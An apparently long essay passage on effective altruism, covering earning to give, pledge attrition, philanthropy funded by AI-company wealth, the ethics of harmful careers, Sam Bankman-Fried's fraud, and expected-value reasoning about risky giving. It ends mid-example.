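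Few of these people are giving on the scale that Kaufman and Wise did. In the 2020 survey, the median person who reported earning to give was donating 4.58 per cent of their income, or $2,000 in total, and only about 30 per cent gave a tenth or more. 80,000 Hours expects people who are earning to give to donate 20 to 50 per cent of their salary, so most of them were not yet earning to give by its definition. Some had only just joined the movement. Among those who joined between 2009 and 2014, the median was around 20 per cent of income, but people who had since lost interest had probably stopped answering the survey.

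Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covers donations by people in all careers. Of 2,056 respondents, 1,423 reported what they had given the year before. The median was $528, or just under 3 per cent of income. About 1.3 per cent of donors, fewer than 20 people, gave 60 per cent of the money. People who said they were earning to give made up about 15 per cent of those who answered the career question and gave nearly half of all donations. Generous people may be more likely to answer questions about donations, in which case typical giving is lower than the reported median.

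Pledges are a better test of whether people keep giving. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* reports that only about 30 per cent of people who promise a tenth of their income for life are still recording donations with the organisation five years later. Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some of the others may be keeping their promise without recording it. But when the organisation surveyed people who had stopped recording, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were still giving.

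Giving What We Can had previously concluded that the average pledger's donations held steady or rose over time. Whitfield (2025) explains in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* that dropping this conclusion cut the estimated value of a pledge by roughly 35 per cent. The next evaluation found that people were lapsing even faster, although those who stayed gave more as the years passed. *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* shows that people who signed from about 2015 onwards stopped recording their donations sooner than earlier pledgers did.

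Someone who plans to donate for 30 years should allow for a good chance that she will stop. Charity workers leave too, but a worker who loses interest has to resign and find another job, while a donor only has to cancel a payment. 80,000 Hours says it has seen many people stick to their plans by pledging in public and spending time with other donors. But it stays in touch with the people most likely to persist, so I would give more weight to the pledge records than to its observations.

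### The money from AI companies

The largest new fortunes come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and whose founders have close ties to effective altruism. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Sataua (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that they held roughly 1.69 billion shares between them. At the offering price, the pledges come to about $112 billion, up from less than $80 billion at the last private price a few weeks earlier.

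The founders' pledges are not binding. According to *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed recipients or dates. The founders may also have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares.

Employees' gifts look more certain. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. If a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million in shares, charity gets $4 million. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring a further $53 billion from the company when shares trade at $95. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Shares can also sit for years in a donor-advised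 fund, an account that lets a donor give to charity now and choose the recipients later, because the law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

Two other pools of AI wealth are less likely to follow effective altruist priorities. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, and has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

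Spending such sums well will be slow. Open Philanthropy increased its grants from about $30 million a year in 2014–15 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, then held them there for several years while it hired staff and studied its results. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, so it has few decisions to make about how to help each family, but it still spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. One obstacle was the supply of mobile phones, which recipients need to receive the money, so it raised investment to increase that supply. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, doubts that many technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe".

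### What is an ordinary gift worth now?

Suppose the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of its funding, so that each doubling brings the same amount of progress. If funding is F, the total good is k·ln F for some constant k, and the next dollar adds k/F. If a field that spends $50 million a year receives another $450 million, its funding rises tenfold, and a $10,000 gift does only as much good as $1,000 did before. In a field that already spends $20 billion, the same $450 million lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 2 per cent. Money from the new billionaires therefore reduces the value of a donor's gift much more in a small research field than in global health.

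The effect on careers can be just as large. MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate does 40 times as much good by donating as by taking a charity job. If the job's value stays the same, a tenfold rise in funding cuts this to four. For a graduate who could work at one of the better charities, his estimate was four times, which would fall to 0.4, so she would do more good in the job. More funding may also make good staff more valuable, which would further favor the job.

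One good argument for small donors is that they protect charities from depending on a single funder. Suppose one donor provides nine tenths of a charity's budget, and there is a 10 per cent chance that he stops giving. If he does, funding falls to a tenth and, on the logarithmic rule, an extra dollar does ten times as much good. The expected value of a dollar from a donor who will give either way is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times its ordinary value. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he sees an outsize role for midsize donors. A group that scrutinises AI companies also has reason to want supporters who own no shares in those companies.

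A donor could also save her money and give it only if the large funder leaves, which by this calculation does more good than giving steadily. But the pledge records suggest that people who put off giving may never do it. Also, if funding for a small field is about to rise tenfold when employees can sell their shares, a gift made before then does up to ten times as much good as the same gift afterwards, provided the large donors wouldn't have paid for the same work later.

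Small donors can also fund projects that large donors don't. 80,000 Hours compares them to angel investors, who back companies too small for venture capital funds. Open Philanthropy often couldn't make small grants to individuals, and it left many problems alone. A donor who knows a promising researcher, or cares about a neglected cause, may find uses for $5,000 that no foundation would spend staff time on. But she has to find them herself, because a donor who follows the same evaluators as the billionaires will mostly add to what they already fund.

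## When is it wrong to earn money in order to give it away?

A donor's gifts may do a great deal of good while her job does harm. MacAskill addressed this problem in the paper that introduced Sophie, where he sorted careers by the moral objections they raise. He calls a career morally innocuous if it faces no strong objection apart from its consequences, and his examples include engineering, private medicine and flying aeroplanes. He classes working for a petrochemical or arms company as morally controversial, along with speculating on wheat, which can make food prices less stable for the poor. He rules out reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man or a child trafficker.

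He calls his case for earning to give in innocuous careers the Weak Claim. His Strong Claim is that altruistic people should often prefer a higher-paying controversial career to an innocuous one, because they can then give more away. Most moral objections to earning to give concern the Strong Claim, though some also apply to innocuous careers such as software engineering and dentistry.

### Would someone else have done the harm?

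Most people think it is wrong to harm some people in order to benefit others, such as by killing one patient and using the organs to save five. MacAskill thinks many controversial jobs are different. Suppose a petrochemical company offers Sophie an engineering job. If she refuses, the company will hire someone else, who will cause about as much carbon dioxide to be released. Nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people who receive her donations are better off. She might also find ways to cut emissions that her replacement would ignore. MacAskill concludes that if the world's poorest people understood the situation, all of them would ask her to take the job.

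He compares her with Jim, a character invented by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one person, who would otherwise die along with them. Williams used the case to attack utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably do it. He objected that utilitarians find the decision too easy.

The wheat trader's case is harder, because she will make different trades from her replacement and so hurt some people the replacement would not have hurt. MacAskill argues that the job can still be right if the harm is a side effect and the good is far greater. In war, an air force may bomb an ammunition factory to end the fighting sooner, even if it foresees that some civilians will die. But it shouldn't kill 100 civilians to save 101, and by the same reasoning the trader's donations must do much more good than her trades do harm.

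The argument about Sophie depends on her replacement doing all the harm she would have done. Economists expect a newcomer to an occupation to add between zero and one job. If a petrochemical engineer's work does 100 units of harm a year and Sophie's arrival adds 0.4 of a job, she adds about 40 units. The hope that she will cut emissions also conflicts with her reason for taking the job, since an engineer who quietly works against her employer's interests is unlikely to get the promotions that would pay for larger donations.

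The replaceability argument would also permit contract killing. If another gunman would have killed the target anyway, the target is no worse off when an altruistic hit man does it and donates the fee. MacAskill rejects such careers for other reasons, including the damage they would do to the idea of earning to give. So he needs another way to distinguish the engineer from the hit man, and the best candidate is that the engineer doesn't intend the harm.

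MacAskill gives the real-life example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill says that anyone who objects to harmful jobs must explain why Schindler acted well. One explanation is that Schindler faced an emergency and had no innocent way to save as many people. A graduate who could be a doctor or a pilot is in a very different position.

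### A rule against harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises much more caution. It says that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem larger. It gives the same advice about doing something clearly wrong within an otherwise acceptable job. MacAskill co-wrote the article, which was first published in June 2017.

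Part of the case against taking a harmful job to donate the pay is that people have rights, which others may not violate just because the total benefit is larger. Someone who thinks only consequences matter should still hesitate, because that view could be wrong. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. If a harmless job pays nearly as well, taking it avoids the risk of a serious wrong for a small loss of pay.

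Other reasons apply even if only consequences matter. People tend to overestimate the benefits of a plan they chose because it looked unusually good, especially when they also stand to gain money or status from it. They also overlook harms that are hard to measure. A donor in a disreputable job can damage the reputation of everyone who shares her cause, make similar jobs seem more acceptable to people who won't donate, and slowly get used to behaving badly. If others stop trusting her, she will find it harder to do good later.

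80,000 Hours doesn't rule out all work that causes harm, since even a doctor will eventually make a serious mistake. Its rough impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would accept a serious violation if the benefits were about 100 times the harm. People who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, while others would want more than 1,000. Benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. It also matters whether the people who lose out have agreed to the risk and whether anyone is being exploited.

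The group applied this to the case of a finance worker who earns $200,000 a year and donates $50,000. It counted a dollar given to a random American as one unit of good, and estimated from GiveWell's 2016 figures that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation produced 80 units. The donations would therefore do as much good each year as giving $4 million to Americans. The average finance worker was estimated to do roughly $70,000 of harm a year to the American economy, so the estimated benefits are more than 50 times the harm.

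That ratio depends heavily on who is harmed. The calculation counts a dollar lost by an American as one unit and a dollar given to a very poor household as at least 20. If the $70,000 of harm fell on families that poor, as it might when speculation raises the price of wheat, the benefits would be less than three times the harm.

The ratio also doesn't show why theft is wrong. On these figures, stealing a dollar from a typical American and spending it on bednets would do 80 times as much good as harm, which is below 100 but well above the threshold of 10 that a consequentialist might accept. The case against theft has to rest on rights, consent and the value of trust, so 80,000 Hours rules out stealing or committing fraud while earning to give, without requiring a calculation.

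Consent can make one job more acceptable than another in the same industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some people deceived borrowers by selling them mortgages and hiding the risk, knowing the borrowers probably couldn't afford them if interest rates rose slightly. A hedge fund trader who profits at the expense of other frequent traders is more like a poker winner, because the losers chose to play. 80,000 Hours guesses that cigarette marketing, factory farming and weapons development do too much harm for donations to justify. It says the same might be true of oil and gas, which would rule out the job MacAskill recommended to Sophie.

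### George and the weapons factory

Some jobs seem wrong for a particular person even if taking them would reduce total harm. Williams imagined George, a chemist deeply opposed to chemical weapons, who is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with far more zeal. Someone who counted only consequences would tell George to accept, but Williams thought George had a strong reason not to.

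Williams argued that a person's deepest commitments are what his life is about, so he can't treat them as one more preference to add to everyone else's. If George had to give up his commitments whenever other people's behaviour changed the calculation, his actions would no longer be his own in any important sense. Williams also thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to stop others doing. On this view, the zealous chemist will be responsible for the weapons he makes. This challenges the replaceability argument that it hardly matters who does the harm.

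MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but argues that most people considering a lucrative career are not in George's position. Many have no deep objection to finance or oil, and many graduates are still working out what their commitments are. Others misunderstand their own commitments. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for a petrochemical company because people who work there usually harm the environment. But if her deeper aim is to limit climate change, and she could do more by taking the job and donating, integrity requires her to rethink her dislike of the company.

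MacAskill gives the example of Engels, who hated his job and the economic system behind it but kept working to support Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have.

This reply works for people who object to a job only because of its effects. But George may be committed to not making weapons himself, regardless of how many the world contains, and the fact that someone else will make more doesn't show that he is mistaken. MacAskill gives no way to tell whether a commitment is of this kind, and people often don't know until they have done the job for a while. The point about young graduates is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one who takes a controversial job before settling her values may find ten years later that she has spent her career on work she now rejects. Engels's example shows that a person can serve a cause through work he despises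 without betraying it, but not that someone who refuses such work has less integrity.

A related worry is that working in a high-paying job supports an unjust economic system. 80,000 Hours replies that giving away 20 or even 50 per cent of one's income is so unusual that it also signals dissatisfaction with how the system distributes money. That is plausible for a donor whose friends know about her gifts, but strangers who know only about her job don't get that signal.

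### Can a good motive survive a high salary?

Even someone with no objection to her job may change once she is in it. MacAskill considers three ways a plan to earn to give can fail. The donor may burn out, as an animal rights activist would if she worked in an abattoir. She may never get the job, perhaps because employers want a ruthlessness she doesn't have. Or she may come to share her colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests announcing the plan publicly, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or signing a legal deed that commits her to give. She could also try the career for a year or two, since he thinks moving from a lucrative job into charity work is fairly easy.

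He adds that these risks don't support the common view that charity work is morally better, since people burn out and lose heart in charities too. That is a fair point about which career is admirable, but it matters less to someone estimating how much good her plan will do, because giving up is one of the most likely ways for it to fail. Most pledgers stop recording their donations within five years, so a large theoretical advantage for earning to give can shrink a lot.

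80,000 Hours thinks a more serious danger is that power corrupts. It worries little about accountants, engineers and doctors, but is wary of people who try to become extremely rich, because they may be tempted to act unethically to protect their fortune. It advises such people to choose strong-willed advisers who will confront them, set up proper corporate governance, and plan how others will help decide where the money goes. It also notes that politicians and heads of large organisations face similar temptations, and that the world would probably not be better if every altruist avoided power.

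### Moral laundering

Donations can also make a fortune look better than it is. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, accuses rich technologists of using the movement for "virtue-washing". She also points out, correctly, that development economists were measuring the cost-effectiveness of aid long before effective altruists, who rely on that research. But this doesn't affect whether a donor earned their money ethically.

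Philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, warns that utilitarians can easily deceive themselves into believing that what benefits them also benefits everyone. She mentions critics who say that earning to give has already been used to justify mansions and expensive vegan restaurants, on the grounds that these would attract other rich donors.

Donors can easily excuse a private jet by saying it attracts other donors, because nobody can check how many it attracts. They can guard against this by making their claims easy to check. For example, Kaufman and Wise publish their income and donations, so anyone can see how much they keep. Critics should also admit that a bednet protects a child equally well whoever paid for it, and that a charity that refuses the money may leave the child worse off without making the donor a better person.

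The charge is stronger when donations are supposed to justify a job that would otherwise be wrong. 80,000 Hours estimated that a finance job which makes a crisis more likely does about $42,000 of harm a year. It said that this arguably made the job wrong for someone who didn't donate effectively, but that a donor's gifts could far outweigh the harm. But the people hurt by a financial crisis are mostly not the people who receive the bednets. Unlike Sophie, the banker can't say that nobody lost by his choice, so he has to rely on the size of the benefit. His case would be much stronger if he were willing to defend the job without mentioning his donations.

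Scharpf applies the criticism to Anthropic, whose founders have pledged most of their wealth, because the company devoted more than 90 pages of its stock market filing to warnings that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". She acknowledges that it refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defenders of people who work there can argue that careful staff make the technology safer than their replacements would. Donations matter little to this dispute, because no plausible gift could outweigh an increased risk of a catastrophe whose possible victims include nearly everyone, and work that reduces the risk is worth doing even for someone who gives nothing away.

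### Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-known person to try earning to give is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, in 2017 and opened the FTX exchange in 2019, according to Courthouse News. His stated goal was to earn to give, and 80,000 Hours featured him on its page about the idea. The group had promoted earning to give heavily in its early years, an approach MacAskill later described as "a marketing strategy" and admitted may have been a mistake, according to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. By 2015 it was recommending the path to only a minority of people, but Bankman-Fried, a young billionaire who said he would give away nearly everything, was still ideal publicity for it.

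FTX grew into the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while transferring billions of dollars of it to Alameda and falsifying records to hide the transfers. He spent the money on property, political donations and investments. In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and police in the Bahamas arrested him a month later. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced him in 2024, said he had repeatedly lied under oath.

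Bankman-Fried has kept fighting the conviction. In April 2026 Kaplan refused him a new trial, ruling that his evidence wasn't new and that the request appeared to be part of "a plan to rescue his reputation" (Konnath 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Bid For New Trial In FTX Case*). On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). He has since asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

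Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that his investments were sound and customers would have got their money back. Some of the investments did do well, and Molly White notes in her newsletter that FTX's stake in Anthropic paid for a substantial part of what customers later recovered. But the appeals court held, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. The moral point is much the same, because customers had agreed to hold cryptocurrency on an exchange, not to lend their savings to a hedge fund, and a good return wouldn't change that.

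80,000 Hours removed him from its page and said it felt betrayed, and was ashamed of having promoted him. It now uses him there as an example of why nobody should do harm "for the greater good", and says his conduct was wrong on any view, even if he told himself the rewards justified the risks.

### How much of the blame belongs to the idea?

Bankman-Fried broke the movement's published advice. The 2017 article told readers not to do things that seem clearly wrong, and 80,000 Hours' definition of earning to give requires a job that the donor thinks is neutral or positive. Hundreds of people in the movement's surveys say they are earning to give, and most have ordinary jobs in which they couldn't steal billions. Many people have committed fraud without any interest in charity. The case therefore tells us little about whether, for example, a software engineer should donate half her salary.

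People who try to become billionaires for the sake of others may think they are justified in taking risks that a merely greedy person would refuse. Someone who wants money for herself will at some point have enough, but there are always more lives to save. Bankman-Fried's remarks about double-or-nothing bets suggest that he thought this way. This may not explain the fraud at FTX, though, since the appeals court described the company as his "personal piggy bank" and much of the spending benefited him. Effective altruists have reason to worry either way, because this reasoning helped him excuse a crime if he was sincere and gave him good cover if he wasn't.

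The danger comes mostly from the largest donors. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues held more than a third of the money that effective altruists were counting on in 2021. If one founder in a hundred turns out to be a fraud, the movement can lose its reputation and much of its funding at once, even though nearly everyone who earns to give is honest.

Weak oversight made Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud much easier. He controlled both the exchange that held the customers' money and the hedge fund that received it, so few people were in a position to stop the transfers. The effective altruism movement also did little to scrutinize him. 80,000 Hours warned in 2021 that FTX could crash, but it didn't discuss whether the business was honest. Charities can't audit a cryptocurrency exchange, but before they hold up a founder as an example to students, they can ask who audits the company, whether its board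 is independent, and whether anyone could stop the founder from moving customers' money.

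## What is expected value, and why use it to choose how to help?

Suppose a donor can pay for a treatment that will certainly save ten lives, or for a project that has a 20 per cent chance of saving 100 lives and will otherwise save nobody. Effective altruists would compare the two by their expected value. For outcomes worth x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the formula is

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

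The treatment has an expected value of 1 × 10 = 10 lives, and the project has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 lives. A risk-neutral donor values a gamble at its expected value, so she funds the project, even though she knows it is four times as likely to save nobody as to save 100 people.

Expected value also matters for choices that don't look like gambles. A bednet may protect a child who would never have fallen ill or one who would have died, and nobody can tell which. Any estimate of what it costs to save a life therefore combines averages and probabilities.

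### What does it cost to save a life?

In July 2026 GiveWell published an estimate for a campaign to hand out 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell had already paid for the nets, and it gave the Against Malaria Foundation another $9.6 million to deliver them. The main steps of the estimate are below, in rounded figures.

| Step | GiveWell's figure | Result |
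|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | 400,000 children |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | About 300,000 extra children protected |
| Years of protection from a net | 1.5 | About 450,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria without the nets | 1.1% | About 5,000 deaths expected |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 50% | About 2,500 deaths prevented |
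| Grant divided by deaths prevented | $9.6 million ÷ 2,500 | About $3,800 per death |

A net costs about $6 to buy and deliver, but reaching a young child costs about $24 because some nets go missing or unused, and many of the people who sleep under the rest are older than five. The $24 covers both buying and delivering the nets, so GiveWell doesn't credit the same children to both grants. Protection is short-lived because nets tear and their insecticide fades.

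GiveWell then adjusts the result. Young children's survival makes up only 63 per cent of the benefits it counts. Preventing deaths among older people makes up another 17 per cent, and the rest comes from the higher incomes that children protected from malaria are likely to earn as adults. GiveWell adds 53 per cent for other benefits, subtracts 25 per cent for problems specific to the grantee, and subtracts about 5 per cent for the grant's effect on other funders. This last deduction used to be larger, but after the American aid cuts of 2025 GiveWell estimated only a 5 per cent chance that anyone else would pay. Its final estimate is $3,700 per life saved.

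To compare a saved life with other benefits, GiveWell measures every programme against giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. It counts doubling such a person's consumption as one unit of value, and cash achieves about 0.003 units per dollar. GiveWell's *Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria, and Zambia* counts preventing a young child's death as 116 units. At $3,800 per death prevented, that is about 0.03 units per dollar, or nine to ten times as much as cash, depending on rounding. The other benefits and the adjustments raise the Ituri campaign's score to 16 times as much as cash. GiveWell currently funds programmes that score at least six times as much.

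The death rate is the least certain figure. GiveWell's range is 0.44 to 1.8 per cent, which by itself could put the score anywhere from 6 to 25. GiveWell calls all these numbers "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to find large differences between programmes.

Estimates for other grants are similar. GiveWell expects its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets across the same country, to prevent about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each (*ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029*, 2026). For grants made from 2022 to 2024, it estimates an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for nets.

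According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million to charities. It expects those grants to save about 86,000 lives. Dividing the money by the lives would overstate the cost of saving a life, because that estimate covers only grants whose main purpose was to prevent deaths. The figure of 86,000 is also an expected value, so no one will be able to list the people saved.

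### The long run

Because a net campaign reaches hundreds of thousands of children, good and bad luck largely even out, and a donor doesn't need to be comfortable with risk to support it. The choice between the treatment and the project is harder. One reason to choose the project is that such choices do more good in the long run.

A donor who makes this choice once has an 80 per cent chance of saving fewer lives with the project than with the treatment. If she makes it ten times, and the projects succeed or fail independently, always choosing the project saves fewer lives only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The probability of saving fewer lives with the project falls to about 2 per cent over 50 choices and about 0.2 per cent over 100.

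This argument holds only for many independent choices of similar size, and a person makes only a few career choices. If 100 projects all rely on the same theory of how schooling raises incomes, they will succeed or fail together, so funding all of them is hardly safer than funding one. Even a large foundation that funded projects with a one-in-a-million chance of success would run out of money before the results averaged out.

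### What does consistency require?

A theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s applies even to a single choice. It makes four assumptions about how a person ranks gambles:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C.
- In that case, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
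- If she ranks A above B, she also ranks a 50 per cent chance of A above a 50 per cent chance of B when the alternative in both cases is the same third thing. The same holds for any other probability above zero.

The last assumption is called independence. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility u, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility:

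EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The theorem doesn't determine these numbers, so utility need not be proportional to lives saved. Suppose a donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives she saves. The treatment then has an expected utility of √10, or about 3.16, and the project has an expected utility of 0.2 × √100 = 2. She can choose the treatment without violating any of the theorem's conditions.

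To get from expected utility to expected lives, effective altruists need the moral premise that the hundredth person saved matters as much as the first. That is hard to deny, since the hundredth person has just as much to lose. A related argument takes the point of view of the people in danger. Suppose the same 100 people are at risk in both cases, and the treatment would save ten of them, chosen by lot. Each has a 10 per cent chance of survival if the donor funds the treatment and 20 per cent if she funds the project, so all 100 would want her to fund the project. If the treatment would instead save ten particular people whom the project can't help, those ten would object, and the argument no longer settles which she should fund.

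### One donor among many

A large loss hurts people more than an equal gain helps them, so it makes sense for a family to insure its only house even if the insurance costs more than the expected loss. A small donor has less reason to choose the safe option, because the people she wants to help don't depend on her alone. If 1,000 donors each fund a separate project with a 20 per cent chance of saving 100 lives, together they will almost certainly save between 17,000 and 23,000 people. If they instead each fund the treatment that saves 10 lives, they will save 10,000.

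*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) uses two donors to show how caution can backfire. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe programme that saves two lives but also does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky programmes are linked: if both donors choose them, exactly one succeeds. Suppose the harm from each safe programme is as bad as losing a tenth of a life. If both donors play safe because they dislike the risk of achieving nothing, together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain.

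Real donors' risks rarely offset each other so neatly. More than 35,000 people gave through GiveWell in 2025, and if its estimate of malaria deaths is too high, the mistake affects all of them. Some donors are also too large for others to offset their losses. GiveWell expects to provide about two thirds of the money for net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029, so if its plan fails, other funders are unlikely to make up for it.

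### Hits-based giving

A grant that will probably fail can still have a high expected value. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who was then running Open Philanthropy, called making such grants "hits-based giving". He compared it with venture capital, in which a few very successful companies make up for the losses on the rest. He said Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. One of his examples of a hit was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

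Suppose a foundation has $10 million for ten grants of $1 million. Proven health programmes save a life for every $4,000, so ten such grants would save 2,500 people. The foundation could instead fund ten research projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of saving 5,000 people and a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. Their expected value is 10 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 5,000 lives, twice as many. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. There is about a 39 per cent chance that exactly one succeeds and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. A single success would save 5,000 people, more than the proven programmes would.

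The foundation can reduce the risk by making more grants, as long as the projects don't all depend on the same idea. With 100 grants of each kind, the research would do worse than the proven programmes only about 2 per cent of the time. But this assumes the 10 per cent estimate is right. If the true chance of success were 4 per cent, each research grant would save 200 people on average and the proven programmes would be better. The foundation would find it hard to tell from experience which figure was right, since ten failures in a row would happen 35 per cent of the time if the chance of success were 10 per cent and 66 per cent of the time if it were 4 per cent.

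A small donor who can't fund ten research projects herself can give to a fund that does. GiveWell made 128 grants in 2025. Its Top Charities Fund supports four programmes with strong evidence. Its All Grants Fund also pays for newer and less proven work. GiveWell is often less sure about individual grants from the All Grants Fund but thinks that together they are the best use of additional money. Donors gave this fund $154 million in 2025, compared with $126 million for the Top Charities Fund. The year before, the Top Charities Fund had received slightly more.

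GiveWell used to present the choice as a matter of preference, with the Top Charities Fund for donors who wanted the most certainty. Late in 2026, it recommended the All Grants Fund to donors in general in *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*. It did so mainly because it needed flexibility as its grants passed $1 billion a year, so the recommendation is only partly an argument for taking risks.

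### Should a donor play safe?

Some philosophers think a donor may reasonably prefer the treatment even if every life counts equally. In Lara Buchak's theory, people can rationally give more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. She rejects the independence condition, on which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem depends.

Her rule starts with the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes in order from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

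u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². If her utility is simply the number of lives saved, the project is then worth 0.2² × 100 = 4 lives, and she chooses the treatment, which is worth ten.

This kind of caution can also justify giving to several charities. Greaves and colleagues imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 and is choosing between bednets and treatment for parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run. Suppose that $1,000 does 22 units of good if spent on nets and they work, and 20 if spent on worm treatment and it works. Giving everything to nets has an expected value of 11, while splitting the money equally has an expected value of 10.5. But splitting halves the chance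 of achieving nothing, from 50 to 25 per cent, if the two risks are independent. With r(p) = p², the split scores 6.5 and nets alone 5.5, so Mustafa should split his gift.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that a person may be cautious on her own behalf but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. Trustees may seem to be a counterexample, because they usually take fewer risks with other people's money than with their own. But they are cautious because a client who depends on them would suffer badly from a loss, whereas the 100 people who could be saved by lot or by the project would all want the donor to take the risk.

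Greaves and colleagues distinguish between a donor who is cautious about how well things turn out and one who is cautious about how much difference she makes herself. The two donors can prefer different programmes. Suppose the rains in a district are equally likely to come or fail. Without help, 10 children will survive if the rains come and none will if they fail. Programme A saves 10 more children either way. Programme B saves nobody if the rains come and 25 children if they fail.

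A donor who dreads achieving nothing may choose A. But the number of survivors is equally likely to be 10 or 20 with A, and 10 or 25 with B. Whatever number of survivors she hopes for, B is at least as likely as A to reach it, and for some numbers it is more likely. Anyone who cares only about how many children survive should therefore prefer B, however cautious they are. Greaves and colleagues conclude that caution about the difference one makes oneself can't be purely benevolent.

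Most small donors who care about the total number of lives saved by everyone have little reason to avoid risk. Suppose other people will save a million lives whatever the donor does, and she values the total by its square root. The treatment increases that square root by 0.005. The project has a 20 per cent chance of increasing it by 0.05, an expected increase of 0.01. She therefore prefers the project by almost exactly two to one, as a risk-neutral donor would. She chose the treatment when she applied the square root only to the lives she saved herself.

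Caution about the total matters more when the world faces a large risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100, a 10 per cent chance of a great success worth +100, and an 80 per cent chance that things stay at 0. A donor can fund bednets, which raise the value of the ordinary case from 0 to 1.25. She can instead fund pandemic preparedness, which cuts the chance of disaster to 9 per cent, or an ambitious research project, which raises the chance of the great success to 11 per cent. Each option adds one unit of expected value. A cautious donor with r(p) = p² would value them as follows.

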